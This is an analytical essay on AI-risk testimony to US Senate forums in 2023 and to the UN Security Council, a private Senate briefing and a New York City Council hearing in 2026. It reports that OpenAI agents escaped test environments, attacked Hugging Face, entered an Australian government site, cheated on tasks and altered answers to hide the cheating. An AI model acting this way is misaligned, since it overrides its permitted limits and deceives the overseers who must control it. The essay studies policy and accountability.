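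Russell was right that a single probability combines how dangerous the technology is with how well people will handle it. Someone might give a low p(doom) only because he expects governments to regulate strictly, so citing his figure as a reason not to regulate would be a mistake. But people still need probabilities to make decisions. Schumer could have asked each person for the chance of catastrophe if Congress did nothing and the chance if developers had to prove their systems safe. The difference would have shown how much each person thought the law would reduce the risk. Russell himself relied on a judgement of this kind when he wrote that moving towards AGI with current levels of safety was an unacceptable risk.

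### Whether the zeros matched financial interest

Russell told Miller that the zeros "coincided almost perfectly" with the people who had a financial interest, including those who worked for AI companies or invested in them. He was disappointed that people's interests shaped their beliefs so much.

Six of the participants clearly fitted his description: Kaplan, Mądry, Casado, Ng, Vijay Balasubramaniyan of the voice security company Pindrop, and Robert Playter of the robot maker Boston Dynamics. Russell may have meant only that nearly everyone who said zero had such an interest, or he may also have meant that nearly everyone with such an interest said zero. The second reading works only if Kaplan and Mądry said zero or were the exceptions that "almost" allowed for. It would have been very strange for Kaplan to say zero, because his text described how models might cause large-scale devastation.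 The first reading is easier to believe, but nobody has published the name of anyone who said zero.

To check the claim, a researcher would need all 17 answers and a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding who had a financial interest. Some people would be hard to classify. Casagrande's company worked for AI developers, yet he was alarmed by what he had found. Ng had written that fear helps non-profits raise money too, which would give MIRI an interest in a high number. With only 17 people, reclassifying one or two could make the pattern much weaker.

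What people meant by zero would also matter. Ng's written estimate was tiny but above zero, and with thirty seconds to speak he could easily have rounded it down. Someone else might have meant that talk of AGI was too speculative for a numerical estimate.

Even a complete list would not show that money had shaped anyone's beliefs. People who think AI is safe are more willing to invest in it or take a job building it, so the same pattern could appear even if everyone were sincere. The written statements also include doubts about the doomsday scenarios from someone without a stake in the industry. Janet Haven, who directs the non-profit research institute Data & Society, called the scenarios "unprovable and unfalsifiable" in *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (2023). She urged Congress to deal first with the harm AI was already doing, such as false arrests and biased medical decisions, but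 wrote that the chance of disaster was still important to take into account.

### Schumer's summary and what attendees described

In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which he thought "we can all agree". AI had great potential but posed immediate and long-term risks. Competition among open-source developers could help make AI safer, if the leading developers took a more open approach. Enforceable rules should prevent a race to the bottom. The federal government should help speed up alignment research.

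At least two of these points were in dispute. If several people had said their p(doom) was zero, they presumably did not agree that AI posed the long-term risks under discussion. The second point is even harder to reconcile with the written statements, in which Russell said that open-source models dramatically increased every danger on his list and Bengio said that open release of the most capable systems could be catastrophic. Either they changed their minds within two hours or Schumer claimed an agreement that did not exist. The last two points probably had wider support, but only because they were so general. Casado opposed licences and Bourgon wanted them, but both could have accepted a sentence about guardrails.

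Schumer also told reporters that the participants had taken a calmer approach than the experts who warn of risks to civilisation, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. In the same article, attendees described a clear divide between people convinced of the existential danger and people who doubted that AGI would arrive soon. Both descriptions could be accurate, since people can disagree completely and stay calm, but a reader who saw only Schumer's would think the experts had become less worried. Senator Todd Young said there were many gradations between doomsday and no doomsday, and wanted a method for measuring them.

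Okezue Bell, president of the technology non-profit Fidutam, gave Miller a different account of the main argument. He said that many participants expected AGI, some of them very soon, and that the dispute was over whether it should be the chief concern. Some argued that dealing with present harms would also prevent later ones. Haven made this case aloud as well as in writing, according to Data & Society (2023). Bourgon took the opposite view. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023), he recalled telling the forum that coming general systems were different and that governments could not reuse the methods of the past fifty years.

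Haven and Bourgon were closer on policy than this suggests. Haven wanted mandatory testing before release and the option not to use a system that failed, and both measures would also help with the problem Bourgon raised. They disagreed about systems that might be dangerous before release. A law against biased hiring software would not stop a company from training an AI system that nobody could control, so Bourgon wanted limits on development.

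Participants also argued about whether warnings of doom were sincere or a way for companies such as OpenAI to win rules that would hurt competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly rejected the second view, although Casado and Ng had both written versions of it. Nobody reported who answered them or how. Some attendees wanted more time on solutions. Russell said that many people had denied there was a risk, but nobody had claimed to know how to keep control of a more intelligent machine.

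### What became of the two companies' promises

Kaplan's main promise concerned Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the US levels for handling dangerous biological materials, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Kaplan wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause" the training of more powerful models if the company could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic would judge for itself whether it had kept up, but Mądry offered no similar commitment to pause.

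Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

Kaplan's statement was accurate when he wrote it. He described a voluntary policy then in force and called such policies early versions. But he did not tell senators that the pause might depend on how far ahead Anthropic was. He had hoped that other companies would adopt similar policies, so that competition would push them all to solve safety problems. Under the new version of the policy, competition became a reason not to pause. Bourgon had warned the same forum that the financial incentive to keep building more capable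 models was almost insurmountable and that voluntary policies would not be enough, and he was right about this promise. Anthropic was no longer bound by the rule Kaplan had described, though it can still choose to stop. It reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Mądry promised less. He said that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which was still being written, would set thresholds that trigger changes in security, development and release, but he did not say where the thresholds would be or what the changes would involve. OpenAI published the first version twelve days after the forum, with four risk levels from low to critical. Under that version, the company would not further develop a model that still rated critical with safeguards in place. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion, the first danger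 on Mądry's list, from the categories the framework tracks.

Cybersecurity stayed on the list. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had critical capabilities, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls (Reuters, *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*). In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI designated Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities. Two days after the designation, OpenAI began releasing a more restricted version to selected customers.

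A threshold did therefore change how OpenAI developed and released a model, as Mądry had said it would. That promise was easy to keep because he had not told senators what OpenAI would do when a model crossed a threshold. Under the 2023 framework, whether development could continue depended on how dangerous a model remained with its safeguards in place, and the designation does not show this for Astra. OpenAI judged this itself, whereas Bengio had wanted developers to prove their case to a regulator with the power to refuse.

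## Public, private and sworn sessions in autumn 2026

Most of the 2023 warnings concerned systems that nobody had built yet. By September 2026, governments had a real incident to discuss. In July, OpenAI's agents, AI programs that can act on their own, escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Within three weeks that autumn, diplomats, senators and city councillors each held a session on the dangers of AI, under very different rules.

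| Session | Speakers | Doors | Oath | Could the hosts compel attendance? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Security Council, 23 September | Three chief executives and Yoshua Bengio | Open | None | No | Film, press summary and some speakers' own texts; the rules also require a verbatim record |
| Senate briefing, 16 September | Three independent experts, according to the announcement | Closed | None reported | No | None public |
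| New York City Council, 5 October | Staff of four AI companies, former employees and outside experts | Open | Yes, for the companies | Yes, by subpoena | Public hearing |

### Why the Security Council met

The Council had discussed AI several times since Clark's briefing, including on 19 December 2024, when US Secretary of State Antony Blinken chaired the meeting. The Council has published a verbatim record of that meeting. The 2026 meeting was the first specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

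France presided over the Council in September and called the meeting. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said it did so because models had got out of control that summer and entered technology companies' systems, according to ABC Color's *El Consejo de Seguridad debatirá hoy las amenazas de la IA* (2026). The Council had four questions to consider: what risks rapid progress in AI posed to peace, how states and others should respond, which diplomatic measures could contain the threats, and how to evaluate and verify models as fast as companies develop them. The last is close to the problem Clark had asked governments to work on. In The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN*, an unnamed European diplomat raised a narrower concern, that algorithms interacting with each other might one day start a war.

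Bengio, who by then co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, spoke first. Sam Altman was due to speak next, with Dario Amodei and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, to follow by video link, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026). Altman and Amodei were briefers and took no oath, although the Associated Press report by Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, says they "testified".

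### Altman and Amodei on losing control

Both executives were much blunter than Clark had been in 2023. Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." Amodei said that if people managed AI poorly, it "could be a risk to humanity as a whole".

Altman's sentence could refer to an AI system that resists its operators or, as Bengio had warned the Senate in 2023, to people gradually handing over their decisions to machines. He seems to have meant at least the second, because Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports him as saying that AI could outpace institutions and make decisions people could no longer understand or control. The difference matters for policy because an off-switch might stop a system that resists its operators, but it would be of little use to a society that depended on AI too much to turn it off.

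Altman also warned about concentrated power, saying that no person, company or country should be able to use the most powerful models to impose a worldview on everyone else. Concentrated power was Clark's main theme in 2023, but Altman raised it alongside loss of control rather than as the principal danger.

Amodei divided the risks into misuse, such as terrorists making biological weapons, and loss of control, in which models' abilities grow faster than their developers' ability to control them. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him calling the problem "the most important global security issue facing the world today".

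To support this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic report *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*, he said that four years earlier AI could barely write a line of code or solve a simple school maths problem. He said that by 2026 it was writing most of Anthropic's code and solving famous open problems in mathematics. He forecast that if this continued for a year or two, or perhaps less, there would be what he called a country of geniuses in data centres. In 2023, his colleague Jared Kaplan had told senators that changes on the scale of the industrial revolution might begin in the coming decade, so Anthropic's public timeline had become much shorter.

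The trend is real, but code and mathematics are unusually favourable examples, because a computer can often check the answers and developers can use those checks in training. Progress may be slower in work where nobody can quickly tell good results from bad. The forecast also shows only that AI may become very capable, not that people will lose control of it.

The events of the summer were better evidence on control. In the text of his speech, *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said the agents had escaped containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide the cheating. An agent that cheats on a test is far less dangerous than one that threatens humanity, but its developer clearly did not control it at that moment. It also tried to avoid detection, which would make a more dangerous system harder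 to stop.

### The pledges to slow down

Amodei pledged that Anthropic would "slow down as much as necessary" to make each new system safe. He added that no company could manage the risks alone.

The promise sounds stronger than the one Kaplan gave the Senate in 2023, but it is vaguer. The reports of Amodei's speech include no test for when slowing down is necessary, and Anthropic would presumably decide. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the company's revised policy of February 2026, which made a pause depend on its lead over competitors. A delegate could usefully have asked whether that condition still applied. But as in 2023, the briefers spoke first and the members followed with their own statements, which is a poor format for getting specific answers.

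Altman told the Council that OpenAI had previously slowed development on its own because of safety concerns. People can check a claim like this, and OpenAI had publicly said in August that it was pausing some internal work on its Astra model. But a past pause does not commit OpenAI to another, and Asharq Al-Awsat does not report that Altman made a promise comparable to Amodei's.

### Whether the race is a choice

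Bengio told ambassadors not to accept the companies' claim that they were trapped in a race. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, and the companies' own choices had produced it. The companies had said they would slow down if they could, and he answered, "They can." He spoke before the executives, so he was replying to what the companies had been saying for months, not to their speeches that day.

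He was right that any company can slow down, and Altman's account of OpenAI slowing alone supports him. But this doesn't answer the companies' main argument, about what happens after one of them slows down alone. If Anthropic stopped training new models and OpenAI did not, Anthropic would lose customers and influence, and the dangerous system might still get built. Each company might sincerely prefer that everyone slow down and still have good reason not to go first. A brief pause does a company little harm, so OpenAI's example does not show that a company could withstand a long one.

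Bengio seems to have accepted much of this, because his next sentence was "we shouldn't count on it." He wanted governments to set the pace by law. His point about choice is therefore mainly about responsibility, since a company that cannot end the race alone still decides how fast it moves and whether to support rules that would bind everyone.

His account leaves out the role of governments. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause". A company that wants a common slowdown is unlikely to get one if its home government opposes it.

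### What they asked governments to do

Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, better ways to evaluate and verify them, an international system for reporting serious safety incidents, and an agreement not to use AI to develop biological weapons.

The first request would add little for most states, because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned developing such weapons since the 1970s. But the treaty has no proper system for verifying compliance, and it doesn't bind terrorists. Verification is the useful part of Amodei's request, because governments could then find out which models give real help with weapons and make companies restrict them.

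Altman wanted standards for measuring capabilities, assessing risks and safeguards, and reporting incidents. He said democratic processes and accountable governments should shape them, because "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he also urged rival countries to cooperate, as some had done over earlier powerful technologies. China has a seat on the Council and does not choose its government democratically. Neither Arab News nor Asharq Al-Awsat reports how Altman would include China in a system built on accountable governments.

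Bengio's requests went further. He said developers should have to show independent experts that a system is safe to train and to deploy, that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicines, aircraft and nuclear power do, and that companies should have to carry liability insurance. The press reports do not attribute a call for licensing to either executive, although Altman had proposed licences to a Senate subcommittee in 2023. Without something like a licence, a regulator could not keep a model off the market for failing its tests.

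Delangue's priorities were different because his company had been the target. He wanted more openness across the industry but thought the biggest risk came from unequal access to powerful AI between attackers and defenders, large companies and everyone else, or strong and weak countries. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Hugging Face had used a Chinese model for its defence because comparable American tools had more restrictions.

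This warning about safeguards that hamper defenders more than attackers is reasonable, but it also serves the interests of a company that depends on open models. Equal access would not help much against biological weapons, because one attacker can kill many people before anyone has a defence.

### How the Council members replied

Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the executives were telling governments that they could not leave it to companies to prevent disaster, and he added that "they are right". He promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek one set of global safety standards. Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and also wanted international regulation.

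Kratsios opposed a global regulatory scheme. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, so the UN should help countries share best practices and build their own expertise. In 2023, Clark had made a similar case for measurement before regulation. But this argument is a weak objection to Amodei's proposals, because common tests and incident reports are ways of understanding the technology.

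China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. According to 尚 and 谭's Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026), Russia's deputy ambassador said that people must keep control of AI but that each state should decide how. Amodei therefore got more support for common standards from Britain and France than from the United States, where his company is based.

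As the Council met, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. Altman might have known more about this than anyone else in the chamber, and in an ordinary legislative hearing somebody would probably have asked him about it.

### What record the meeting left

The Council's rules require a verbatim record of this meeting, as they did in 2023, and the UN issued a press summary. Bengio published his speech in full, and the American and Chinese missions published their governments' statements. Anyone who has not checked the verbatim record or the film has to rely on reporters for what Altman and Amodei said.

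The reports agree well on the main quotations. Borenstein and Peltz's version of Amodei's sentence about humanity differs from the one in Arab News by a single "that", and the press quotations from Bengio match his text. The exact English wording of Altman's remark about slowing down and of Amodei's timeline is less certain, because both come from an Arabic translation. The UN also offers automatic transcripts of meetings, but warns that they are produced by speech-recognition software and are not official records.

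### The private Senate briefing of 16 September

A week before the Council met, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont had arranged a briefing for senators of both parties. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the plan, for a discussion of the "extraordinary dangers" of AI. The session would be private, and Stan (2026), in *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, named three speakers:

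- **Geoffrey Hinton**, a Nobel Prize-winning computer scientist, who left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks.
- **Max Tegmark**, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology.
- **Ajeya Cotra**, an AI safety researcher who had helped investigate the attack on Hugging Face.

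The briefing evidently took place, since *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026) referred to it three days later. It is less certain that all three experts spoke, because the evidence comes from announcements made beforehand. There is apparently no public list of the senators who attended, so "bipartisan" could mean that one Republican came or that twenty did.

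The experts' remarks to the senators are not public either. Tegmark later told Fox News Digital that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI", a reference to the US agency that approves medicines. He may well have told the senators the same, but the interview does not show that he did.

The experts' earlier estimates are also easy to misread. Common Dreams' *Sanders Sets Briefing on 'Extraordinary Dangers' Posed by Breakneck AI Development* reported that Hinton had put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. It also cited Cotra's 2023 estimate of a roughly 50 per cent chance that AI would be making most important economic and social decisions by around 2040. These figures measure different things, since AI could take over many decisions without causing human extinction. A reader who saw both in an article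 about the briefing could easily conclude that senators had heard two competing estimates of the same risk.

Common Dreams also called the briefing a "hearing", although nothing in the reports suggests that a committee held it. If no committee did, the Senate's rules on closed meetings and transcripts did not apply, as they had not applied to the 2023 forums.

The briefing is also easy to confuse with two public events. On 15 September, Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, spoke at a conference that Tegmark's institute held in Washington. The Straits Times' *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment* quotes Sanders as saying there that he planned a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. In April, Sanders livestreamed a roughly 75-minute panel from the Capitol with Tegmark and three other researchers, including Yi Zeng, who had briefed the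 Security Council with Clark. Tegmark said on the panel that the risk of civilisation collapsing was probably well above 20 per cent if AI remained unregulated, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026).

At the April event, Sanders complained that there had been "no serious discussion" of the extinction threat in the Senate. This was a slight exaggeration. The Senate spent two hours on the threat in December 2023, but very few senators attended.

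The speakers he chose for September were independent experts, not company executives. They had no AI product to sell and could criticise the companies freely, but they weren't neutral, as Tegmark's institute had campaigned for a pause in AI development since 2023. Outside experts also usually know less about a company's unreleased models than its staff do. Cotra was a partial exception because of her work on the Hugging Face attack, so her evidence would probably have been the most useful to senators.

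The main argument for closing the 2023 forums was that executives would speak more candidly. That argument applies poorly to Hinton and Tegmark, who had been giving the same warnings in public for years. Privacy may instead have helped the senators by letting them ask basic questions or express doubts about their party's position, but nobody can tell without an account from someone in the room.

### The New York City Council hearing of 5 October

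The New York City Council could issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear, which neither the Security Council nor Sanders could do. After its speaker, Julie Menin, threatened to issue one, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to attend and testify under oath, according to Key4biz's *AI, New York convoca i big sotto giuramento*.

Menin subpoenaed SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because it had not answered the Council's requests, according to Stan (2026) in *'These firms owe it to the public'*. CBS News reported in *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing* that the company wrote that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend the hearing, and that the city began to pursue legal action. Musk had given the gravest warning reported from the first Senate forum three years earlier, but his company did not attend this public hearing, where councillors could have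 questioned it under oath.

All 51 council members were due to take part, which is rare. The city called the hearing the first of its kind in the world, but that can be true only in a narrow sense, perhaps for a city council, because Altman had testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023.

Menin said beforehand that she wanted to ask the companies about a kill switch: "How would a kill switch work? Would that be effective?" These questions suit a sworn witness because much of the answer is factual. A company knows whether it can shut down all its agents, whether it has tested doing so, and how long the shutdown took. It is harder to know whether a switch would be effective, because one in the company's own data centre might not stop an agent that had copied itself elsewhere, or a model that anyone could download.

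The councillors were also considering ten bills. The proposals included rewards for employees who report safety problems, a right for New Yorkers harmed by AI agents to sue, and independent checks on AI systems. A city cannot regulate the whole industry, but any other legislature can use sworn evidence given in public.

Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic after criticising how the industry handled risk, told the councillors that AI systems were getting close to improving themselves by doing research that people used to do. He had earlier said that AI could destroy humanity by 2030. His knowledge of what happened inside Anthropic was probably more valuable than his forecasts, because a company that disputes a former employee's account has to provide facts of its own.

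### What the oath produced

The subpoena power produced the clearest result, rather than the oath. Four companies attended after Menin threatened to compel them, and the fifth held out until she pursued it further. Key4biz explained that the city could ask the New York State Supreme Court, a trial court despite its name, to enforce the order. SpaceXAI testified at a follow-up hearing later in October, but Menin called its testimony "simply unacceptable", according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. She was promoting legislation and had been fighting the company for weeks, so she was not an impartial judge. Even so, a subpoena evidently could not guarantee answers she found adequate.

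The oath made lying riskier for the witnesses, though a false answer to a city council would presumably fall under New York's perjury law rather than the federal statute. It did not cover the letters OpenAI and Meta had sent the councillors before the hearing, which CBS News quoted. OpenAI wrote that it tests models for dangerous capabilities and monitors "for failures of our safeguards", and Meta wrote that safety was "core to everything we do". Both statements are so vague that repeating them under oath would have carried little risk. OpenAI would have told the councillors far more by naming the tests its agents had passed before they attacked Hugging Face.

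An oath cannot produce a reliable probability of catastrophe either. Schumer asked participants at the closed forum in 2023 for one. If a councillor asked a company the same question in public, anyone could compare the answer with the company's private estimates if those ever became public. But a witness could truthfully reply that the company had no agreed figure, and the councillor would then have to ask what evidence it had used to decide that its models were safe enough to release.

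## What the missing Senate record prevents

The New York councillors questioned their witnesses in public, while the hosts of the Senate forums kept no public record of what their guests said. How much this matters depends on what people could have done with a record. To hold someone to account for a statement, they need to be able to do four things:

- attribute it, by finding out who said it and in roughly what words
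- check it against facts, either at the time or later
- challenge it, by making the speaker explain or defend it
- attach a consequence to it, such as a prosecution if it was a lie or a new law if it was a sound warning

| Setting | Attribute | Check | Challenge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council, 18 July 2023 | Yes, nearly word for word | Yes, but Clark made few precise claims | No questions | No decision |
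| Senate subcommittee, 25 July 2023 | Yes, word for word | Yes, including dated forecasts | Questions from four senators | Perjury law applied; no compulsory tests followed |
| First forum, 13 September 2023 | Fragments only | Rarely | Harris and Zuckerberg argued; most senators could not ask questions | None known |
| Eighth forum, 6 December 2023 | Written statements, but little of the discussion | Written claims only | Opponents were in the room, but few of their replies are known | A roadmap without names |
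| Private Senate briefing, 16 September 2026 | No | No | Unknown | Unknown |
| Security Council, 23 September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Some members disagreed, in speeches | None reported |
| New York City Council, 5 October 2026 | Yes | Yes | Questions under oath | Perjury law applied; ten bills under discussion |

A missing transcript matters most in the first three columns. Written statements partly make up for it. Critics can compare Jared Kaplan's promise of a pause with Anthropic's later policy only because he made the promise in writing. The last column is weak even for the open meetings, so a record alone is not enough to make anything happen.

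### Amodei under oath

Dario Amodei appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023 with Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who both later took part in the eighth forum. *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's printed record of the hearing, shows that the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, asked all three to stand and take an oath, as was the committee's custom. Amodei therefore risked prosecution if he knowingly said something false and material.

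In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted the risks of AI by when they would arise. Short-term risks, such as bias and misinformation, were already present. The medium-term risk, two to three years away, was that people would use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. In the long term, AI systems that act on their own might become hard to control and, at the extreme, could threaten humanity.

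Amodei gave the most detail on biology. Over six months, Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had studied whether AI could supply the difficult steps of making a biological weapon, the ones that can't be learned from Google or a textbook. They found that the models available then could supply some of these steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would be able to supply all of them within two to three years unless developers and governments put safeguards in place.

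Amodei based this forecast on three trends. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, the chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and the algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these give growth of roughly six to twenty times a year, or at least thirtyfold in two years. This is a good reason to expect much better models, but it does not show how much better a model must be to supply the missing steps, and Amodei gave no measurement of that.

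He was more tentative about losing control of AI. He called the long-term risks "at least potentially real" and thought lawmakers might do best to approach them indirectly, by practising on nearer ones. Even so, he wanted the law to require new models to pass safety tests before release, and thought these could include tests of whether a model can escape control. He wrote that standards this strict might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

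### What the questions added

The hearing lasted two and a quarter hours, about as long as the Security Council meeting a week earlier, but it had three witnesses instead of eighteen speakers. Senators could therefore follow up. The Senate Judiciary Committee record contains several things that are not in Amodei's prepared statement:

- **Dates.** Senator Josh Hawley asked each witness what Congress should do at once. Amodei replied that for biological risks he would target "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".
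- **The timing of autonomous AI.** He had given no date for this in writing. In answer to Blumenthal, he said the risk was more than two to three years away but "might not be a whole lot more than that".
- **Tests that fail.** He expected that developers would at least once, and perhaps repeatedly, test a system, think it safe and turn out to be wrong. He therefore supported a way to recall models.
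- **Accidents.** He agreed that companies should have to report serious failures and did not think this would hold back innovation.
- **Google's stake.** Hawley put it at 300 million dollars and at least 10 per cent of Anthropic, and Amodei said this sounded broadly correct. Google had no control over any board seats, he added.

The missing answer about failed tests would probably be the most useful. Jack Clark had just told the Security Council that sensible regulation starts with evaluation, but he didn't say what should happen when an evaluation misses a danger. Blumenthal got an answer from Clark's company simply by asking about "safety brakes".

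The senators also missed a good deal. Five attended, and four asked questions. They spent much of the time on election misinformation, Google's power, copyright in country music and the pay of workers in Kenya. Nobody asked Amodei how much of a slowdown might be necessary, whether Anthropic would accept one, or how his team had run the biology study. He had offered senators the details in a private briefing. It makes sense to withhold instructions that could help an attacker, but he could have described the method safely. Rocco Casagrande did so in December in his written statement for the eighth forum, which probably covers some of the same work, so the closed forum produced the better public evidence on this subject.

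One of Amodei's sworn answers appears to be wrong. While explaining how Anthropic protected privacy, he told Hawley, "We don't train on, you know, publicly available information." But Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, a technical description it published that month, listed publicly available information from the internet among its training data. Amodei was talking about personal information and probably misspoke. Hawley moved on without noticing. Anyone can still use the transcript to check the answer against the model card, but if an executive made a similar mistake at a forum, only the people in the room could have caught it.

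Amodei's dated forecast can be checked in the same way. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone making a biological weapon. That fits his dates fairly well, but it was the company's own judgement, and it did not establish that the model could supply every missing step.

Amodei apparently gave no written answers that would add to this. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that senators could send questions, but the printed volume lists none, and the hearing's web page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), doesn't link to any. Four senators sent Sam Altman written questions after his hearing that May, and his answers to all four are in its printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Senators sent him written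 questions again after he appeared before the Commerce Committee in 2025, and his responses are in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

### Three Anthropic appearances

Clark, Amodei and Kaplan, all co-founders of Anthropic, warned governments within five months of each other.

| | Clark, Security Council, 18 July | Amodei, Senate subcommittee, 25 July | Kaplan, eighth forum, 6 December |
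|---|---|---|---|
| Oath | None | Yes | None |
| Surviving words | Whole speech | Prepared text, speech and answers | Prepared text |
| Biological weapons | AI might help someone make one | Substantial risk in two to three years | A possible misuse, but no imminent concern from the systems of 2023 |
| Loss of control | Not mentioned | A possible threat to humanity, perhaps soon after the biological risk | Systems may become hard to steer |
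| Request | Government investment in testing | Compulsory tests, better security and money for research on testing | None |
| Questions | None | From four senators | Schumer's on p(doom); others unknown |

Clark's speech and Amodei's testimony were only a week apart, so new evidence is unlikely to explain why Clark left out the threat to humanity and Amodei included it. They had different audiences and probably different aims. An ambassador who heard only Clark would have learned that a few companies were gaining too much power, but not that one of those companies expected a grave threat to national security by about 2026, as Amodei told the Senate.

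The differences between Amodei and Kaplan are harder to interpret. Their statements are consistent, because Amodei also thought the models of 2023 were unreliable helpers. But in July Anthropic asked the Senate to make tests compulsory, and in December it asked for nothing. By then the company had published its own safety policy, and President Biden had ordered developers to report test results. Anthropic may have thought these were enough for the moment. Kaplan may also have called for compulsory tests aloud, or assumed that senators knew Amodei's position.

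At a hearing, a senator could have read Kaplan the recommendation Amodei had made and asked whether the company still supported it. Someone may have done this at the forum, which Bengio and Russell, who had testified with Amodei in July, also attended. If so, none of the 17 participants seems to have described the exchange in public.

Anthropic's later position is easier to trace. In June 2026 the company proposed a law requiring frontier developers to test their models, publish summaries and hire an independent evaluator, with fines linked to worldwide revenue (Quartz, 2026). Amodei wrote then that it was time "to go beyond transparency" to binding rules, and compared AI to cars, aircraft and medicines. In his 2023 testimony he had already compared AI to cars and aircraft and asked for tests that models must pass. Without the hearing record, a reader could easily mistake the 2026 proposal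 for a new idea.

Clark also attended the first forum in September, but no word of what he said there is public.

### Tracing claims through the roadmap

The forums produced one official document, a 31-page text by the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Its appendix names every participant, but the document does not connect any of them with a claim, so readers cannot use it to trace an idea back to the person who proposed it.

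The four senators' most specific recommendation was that the government spend at least 32 billion dollars a year on AI innovation outside defence. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official advisory body, and wrote that everyone at the second forum supported its spending levels. Ylli Bajraktari, the commission's former executive director, was at that forum. Readers can't tell from the roadmap whether he proposed the figure there or someone with nothing to gain from it did. Knowing this would help them judge how much weight to give the unanimous support.

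On long-term risk, the senators were much less definite. In the introduction they mentioned "the threat of potential doomsday scenarios". They encouraged companies to test systems thoroughly and not to release any that fail industry standards, but they left open who would write the standards. They also asked Senate committees to:

- consider rules based on what AI systems can do, covering short-, medium- and long-term risks
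- work out when developers should have to have a model evaluated before release
- define AGI, then estimate how likely it is and how large the risks would be
- decide when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it as secret

These are sensible tasks, but they are mostly questions. Bourgon and Bengio had given the eighth forum their own answers, and they wanted regulators with the power to stop a dangerous system. The recommendations do not mention extinction, a loss of control or a licence for developers. The senators may have rejected these ideas, failed to agree on them, or never discussed them among themselves.

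Written statements allow some guesses about where the ideas came from. Hodan Omaar had proposed an institute to define AGI, and the request for a definition resembles her idea. The three time periods match the ones Amodei used at a July hearing outside the series. But other people had used similar phrases, so the resemblance proves little.

The hosts' accounts of the eighth forum don't match either. In his closing statement in December, Schumer listed enforceable rules among the points he thought everybody could accept. In the roadmap five months later, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, which included Schumer, reported a much weaker agreement, writing that participants "mostly agreed" on the need for more research and collaboration. Without a transcript, readers can't tell which account is closer to what participants said.

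### The case for closed doors

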